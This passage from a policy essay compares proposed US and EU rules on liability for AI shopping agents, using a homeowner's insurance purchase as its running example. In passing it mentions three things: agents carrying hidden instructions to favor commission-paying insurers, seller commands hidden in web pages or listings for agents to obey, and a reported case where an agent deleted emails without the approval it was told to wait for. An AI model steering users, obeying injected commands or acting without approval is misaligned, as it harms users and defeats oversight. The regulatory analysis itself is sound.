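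The draft also covers only AI agents that a user has authorized to deal with one of the large platforms. Few insurers have 50 million customers, so an AI agent that shopped only on insurers' own websites might never have to register or owe these duties, even though it would do the same work as a broker.

#### Records without reasons

An AI agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request. This would be an improvement, because today the companies the homeowner might want to sue hold the logs. But the records might show only that the agent bought the $1,380 policy, and not that it had seen the $1,450 policy or had hidden instructions to prefer certain insurers.

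Goodman points out that nobody can yet produce a reliable record of why an AI agent did something. She also expects that a plausible mistake about what the user wanted will be hard to distinguish from deliberate favoritism. She thinks a law can still be useful before the technology is ready if the government can push companies to develop it, but she doubts that the FTC is well placed to do this. The Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president can fire the commissioners of independent agencies, and an FTC under political pressure might not decide fairly which providers to register.

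#### What the homeowner could claim

The draft gives users no right to sue. They can complain to the FTC, which enforces the law as if it were one of its own consumer protection rules. A provider must take "reasonable measures" to make its AI agents comply, and the draft attributes an AI agent's violations to the provider when they amount to a "pattern or practice". One badly chosen insurance policy is not a pattern. (Another clause seems to let the FTC deregister a provider whose AI agent has broken its duties even once, and the draft doesn't explain how the two fit together.)

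When the FTC does bring a case, it must count each affected user as a separate violation, so the provider of an AI agent that steered 10,000 people could face 10,000 fines. That is a strong deterrent, but the fines go to the government. Under its existing powers, the FTC can also ask a court to order refunds and damages when a company breaks a consumer protection rule. The homeowner might therefore get some money if the FTC acted, but it is unlikely to act over a single house.

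The homeowner could still sue under state law, because the draft bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. The bill might help with that lawsuit, since a court could look to the federal duties when deciding what care the provider owed. No contract, terms of service or user consent can waive or limit those duties, so a provider could no longer rely on a clause telling users to check everything themselves. It is less clear whether the provider could keep a $240 cap on damages, because a cap restricts what the user can recover rather than what the provider must do.

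The ban on consenting to conflicts of interest goes further than agency law, which allows a principal to accept a conflict after full disclosure. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push providers away from advertising and toward subscriptions or flat fees. Some people who would accept a slightly biased free service might lose that option.

#### From the draft to S. 5051

Warner introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051. The U.S. Senate record lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill keeps the draft's main parts: access to platforms, registration, duties that users cannot waive, and FTC enforcement with per-user penalties.

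The law firm mainly criticizes the bill for not dividing losses among users, sellers, platforms and providers when an AI agent goes wrong. The firm gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that leads to a much more expensive booking than the user expected. The bill also doesn't settle when an AI agent can legally bind its user. It assumes that AI agents will enter a platform through a separate interface, and doesn't address software that controls the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Assistant does.

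The draft sets up a group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent harm from fraud, misuse and "genuine mistake" by AI agents. But the group's job is to protect businesses and the government. The clause leaves out users, who are the most likely to bear the loss.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states. It would also add nearly twenty new obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, so the text may change a great deal.

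The legal scholar Christoph Busch had already argued for including AI agents in the Act. EU consumer law needed updating on this point, because it mostly assumes that a human reads the offer and clicks the button. Under the 2005 directive, for example, the test is whether a practice would mislead the "average consumer". If a seller hides a command on a web page for AI agents to read, no consumer sees it, and a court would have to decide whether the seller has misled the consumer through the software.

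The proposed Digital Fairness Act would regulate AI shopping agents, among other subjects, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but list AI agents among the matters that need careful study in the coming weeks. They are not yet convinced that the proposal protects consumers well on this issue.

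An older EU rule may matter as much as the new ones. Since 2022, the EU has banned companies from showing search results without clearly disclosing when a seller has paid for a higher ranking. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) carries over the existing list of banned practices, including this one. An AI agent that ranked insurance policies by commission without disclosing it would probably break this rule. The rule is harder to apply to an agent that shows the user only one policy, or buys one for them, because there may be no "search results".

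This would restore the check on conflicts of interest, at least in the form of disclosure. The experiment with sponsored books suggests that disclosure alone may not change what people choose.

European consumers with an individual claim are better placed than Americans would be under Warner's bill. Since 2022 they have had a right to remedies, including compensation, when an unfair practice harms them. If the final regulation keeps that right, a homeowner whose AI agent hid a commission could claim the shortfall from the provider. A claim over an honest mistake would be harder, because the homeowner would have to argue that the provider fell short of the "professional diligence" that the 2005 directive expects, perhaps by releasing an agent it had never tested on insurance.

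CERRE had hoped that the Act would clarify how to share the loss from a wrong purchase. The European Commission's summary of the new rules covers manipulative design, influencers, unfair personalization, addictive products, pricing and fairness in contracts, but does not mention that question. The Commission also wants the power to handle some consumer enforcement cases itself, which it says would require replacing the directive with a regulation. An agent provider that now deals with 27 national versions of the law could then face a single EU-wide investigation.

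### A duty of loyalty for developers and providers

Genasci Smith and colleagues at Stanford propose that Congress make both the model developer and the agent provider fiduciaries. The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the AI agent, avoid steering users in ways that materially hurt them, and get informed consent before using data for anything except the task. They would also need the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial transactions.

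The duty would apply only when an AI agent acts with a user's authority, and only within the task the user has delegated. This limit is modeled on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which makes people who manage US pension plans fiduciaries "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. The same company could therefore owe a user a duty of loyalty when its software buys insurance for them, but not when it writes them a poem. This answers the objection that a general assistant can't feasibly be a fiduciary for every user in every task.

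The pension law also makes a fiduciary who breaches a duty repay the plan's losses. If Congress copied that part, a homeowner whose AI agent chose the insurer that paid the provider $140 would have a claim for the full shortfall. But the proposal covers only disloyalty. If the agent picked the smaller policy because it misjudged the cost of rebuilding, the homeowner would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. The approval step wouldn't help much either, since the policy would have looked fine to the homeowner.

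The Stanford proposal also does not divide the loss between the developer and the provider. A developer might not know that a provider had written commissions into its AI agent's instructions. The proposal covers only AI agents under a company's control, which may protect that developer, but lawsuits would then be mainly about whether a company controlled the agent.

#### Making steering visible

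Genasci Smith and colleagues don't expect lawsuits to be the main form of enforcement, because steering is designed to be invisible and each victim usually loses too little to sue. They want companies to tell the FTC about serious incidents, such as unauthorized actions, financial damage and major departures from instructions. In one case from February 2026, a security researcher at Meta told her AI agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for approval, but it deleted them anyway.

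Such reports would begin to make up for the lack of a BrokerCheck for AI agents. They would work best for mistakes that users notice. A provider that earns money from steering has little reason to report it, and may not regard it as an incident.

The Stanford proposal also calls for digital credentials that let a bank or shop confirm who the user is, who controls the AI agent, and what it may do. Warner's draft directs the government's standards agency, NIST, to develop something similar but doesn't require providers to adopt it. The Stanford proposal would make adoption a condition of registering with the FTC. An insurer could then see which company had sent an order, and a court would have a record of it.

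### The SEC's withdrawn rule

In the US, the SEC tried and failed to ban this kind of steering by brokers and investment advisers. Its July 2023 proposal would have required them to look for conflicts of interest in the software they use with investors, and to eliminate any conflict that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's or neutralize its effect.

For example, a firm whose software ranked funds partly by how much the firm earned on them could have removed its earnings from the formula. The main change was that telling investors about the conflict would no longer have been enough. Schwab might have had to change its robo-adviser portfolios even if it had fully explained the cash in them.

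The proposal would have restored the check on conflicts of interest more fully than a disclosure rule could. But it would not have compensated injured investors directly, because the SEC would have enforced it and the Supreme Court decided in 1979 that clients generally cannot sue for damages under the Investment Advisers Act.

The SEC approved the proposal by three votes to two, and the industry strongly opposed it, mainly because it was so broad. It covered almost any algorithm, model or similar method that predicts or guides investors' behavior, and critics complained that this could include a spreadsheet. The two dissenting commissioners also objected that it treated disclosure as inadequate. The SEC considered issuing a revised version but never did. After the change of administration, it withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with 13 others.

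The rule failed partly because of an election and partly because of its wording, which is easier to fix. A narrower rule could cover only software that recommends or buys a product for a particular customer, when the firm earns more from some choices than from others. This would exclude spreadsheets but still cover the AI agent in the insurance example.

### Certified delegation

Other proposals focus on dividing the loss. Under certified delegation, an AI agent that met verifiable standards would get a protected right to operate a user's account on a platform, and the agent provider, the platform and the account holder would split liability. Zhang and Xu's model supports this kind of conditional access.

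The split could depend on who was best able to prevent the mistake. The table gives a hypothetical version.

| What went wrong | Who would pay |
|---|---|
| The AI agent ignored a clear instruction | Agent provider |
| The platform accepted an order that exceeded the signed mandate | Platform |
| The user shared a password after a warning, and a thief used it | Account holder |
| The AI agent obeyed a command hidden in a listing | Agent provider, or the platform if it knew about the listing |

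Dividing losses by fixed percentages would be simpler but could make everyone less careful. Suppose a check costs the provider $80 per user and prevents a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss. The check is worth making because it avoids an expected loss of $100. But if the provider bears only 60% of any loss, its expected share is $60, and it saves money by skipping the check. The platform and the user may be unable to make the check themselves.

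A split based on fault avoids this problem but requires someone to find out what happened. The homeowner shouldn't have to do that, and joint liability would leave it to the companies.

Certified delegation mainly restores the check on who is acting and with what permission. It does less to check suitability, unless the certifier tests whether the AI agent gives good advice. Platforms might also try to influence the standards. Amazon, for example, has its own AI agents and would benefit from a test that its rivals found expensive to pass. Warner's draft addresses part of this risk by barring certifiers that get most of their revenue from a single provider or platform, but a certifier could still get all of its revenue from the industry as a whole.

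### Registered entities for AI agents

In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib start from the problem of identifying which AI caused a loss. Software can run as thousands of copies at once, and a copy may vanish when its task is done. They propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation", which people would own but AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued.

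If one of these companies had bought the insurance, the homeowner would know whom to sue. That restores one function of a human broker, but a registered entity might have no money and no insurer. A provider could set up a separate company for its insurance business, leave $10,000 in it, and pay out the profits every month. A homeowner who won a lawsuit against that company would collect only the $10,000.

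People made similar objections when the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, partly because they feared that manufacturers would use it to escape liability. The algorithmic corporation is less radical because it has human owners, but limited liability protects them too. The proposal would be much safer for users if each entity had to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance, or if the provider had to cover what the entity couldn't pay.

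### Licences and compulsory insurance

Another approach is to regulate the agent provider as many countries regulate a human broker. In US insurance, this may need enforcement more than new law, because states already require a license to sell insurance. A legislature could settle whether an agent provider is selling insurance.

Licensing the company makes more sense than examining its software. Providers update their models often, and Allouah and colleagues found that a new release of the same model can favor different products, so an AI agent that passed an exam in March might behave differently in June. A regulator could require the company to test each version before release, keep the results, and open its records to inspectors, as the SEC does with registered robo-advisers. This would be expensive for small providers, and some would probably leave the market.

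Compulsory insurance addresses the other half of the problem, that a provider may have no money to pay claims. It may cost less than providers fear. Suppose an agent provider buys home insurance for 100,000 people, 2% of the policies are $150,000 too small, and one house in 1,000 burns down each year. About 100 houses burn down, two of them underinsured, leaving $300,000 in uninsured losses. Covering those losses would take $3 per customer from a $140 commission, before the insurer's own costs.

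The price depends heavily on how well the AI agent works. Cookson and colleagues estimated that 74% of the policyholders in their study of the Marshall Fire had too little cover. If an AI agent did no better, and the average gap were still $150,000, the cost would rise to $111 per customer. An insurer would therefore have good reason to test the AI agent before covering its provider, and to charge less for a better agent. Human brokers don't usually face this cost, because in states such as California they have no general duty to recommend enough cover.

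Disasters are a bigger problem. If a wildfire destroyed 1,000 of these customers' houses, 20 inadequate policies would produce $3 million in claims, more than the EU's minimum annual cover for an insurance intermediary. If a faulty update had made every policy inadequate, the claims would total $150 million. Insurers don't like risks that can produce many claims at once, and some already exclude AI from their policies. A legislature that made insurance compulsory before insurers were willing to sell it would in effect ban the service.

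Insurance also pays only what the provider owes. To help the homeowner, a law would have to combine insurance with a duty to choose a suitable policy and a ban on low damage caps. Of all these proposals, this combination would give the homeowner the best chance of recovering the $150,000.

### The case for existing law

Legislators could also leave the matter to the courts. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a model federal law by AI policy writer Dean Ball (2025), is intended to "clarify and reinforce the common law" as a way of holding AI companies accountable. It would combine this with transparency rules for the most advanced AI systems and a three-year "learning period", to avoid a patchwork of precautionary regulations.

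There are good reasons to wait before passing new laws. General rules can outlast the technology they were written for, as UETA's definition of an electronic agent seems to have done, but detailed rules can go out of date before they start. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 and, as Genasci Smith and colleagues note, replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. A court could already apply the negligence standard for brokers to an agent provider without a new statute. Losses from AI shopping also still seem small enough that waiting a few years would do little harm.

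But courts can develop the law only when somebody brings a case and a judge decides it. A provider that expects to lose can settle, which sets no precedent for the next user. Until a court rules otherwise, the starting point for assigning responsibility is the terms of service, which the provider writes.

Some legislators want courts to keep deciding who is responsible but want to make it easier to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has circulated a draft bill to help people harmed by AI systems sue developers. Such a bill could provide what Warner's lacks, particularly if it also covered agent providers and purely financial losses.

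Existing law is most useful to someone like the homeowner, who can show a large loss, a clear instruction and a cheap alternative. It is much less useful to a traveler who overpaid by $750 for a sponsored flight. The traveler would have to discover that a cheaper flight existed and then spend more than $750 on a lawyer.
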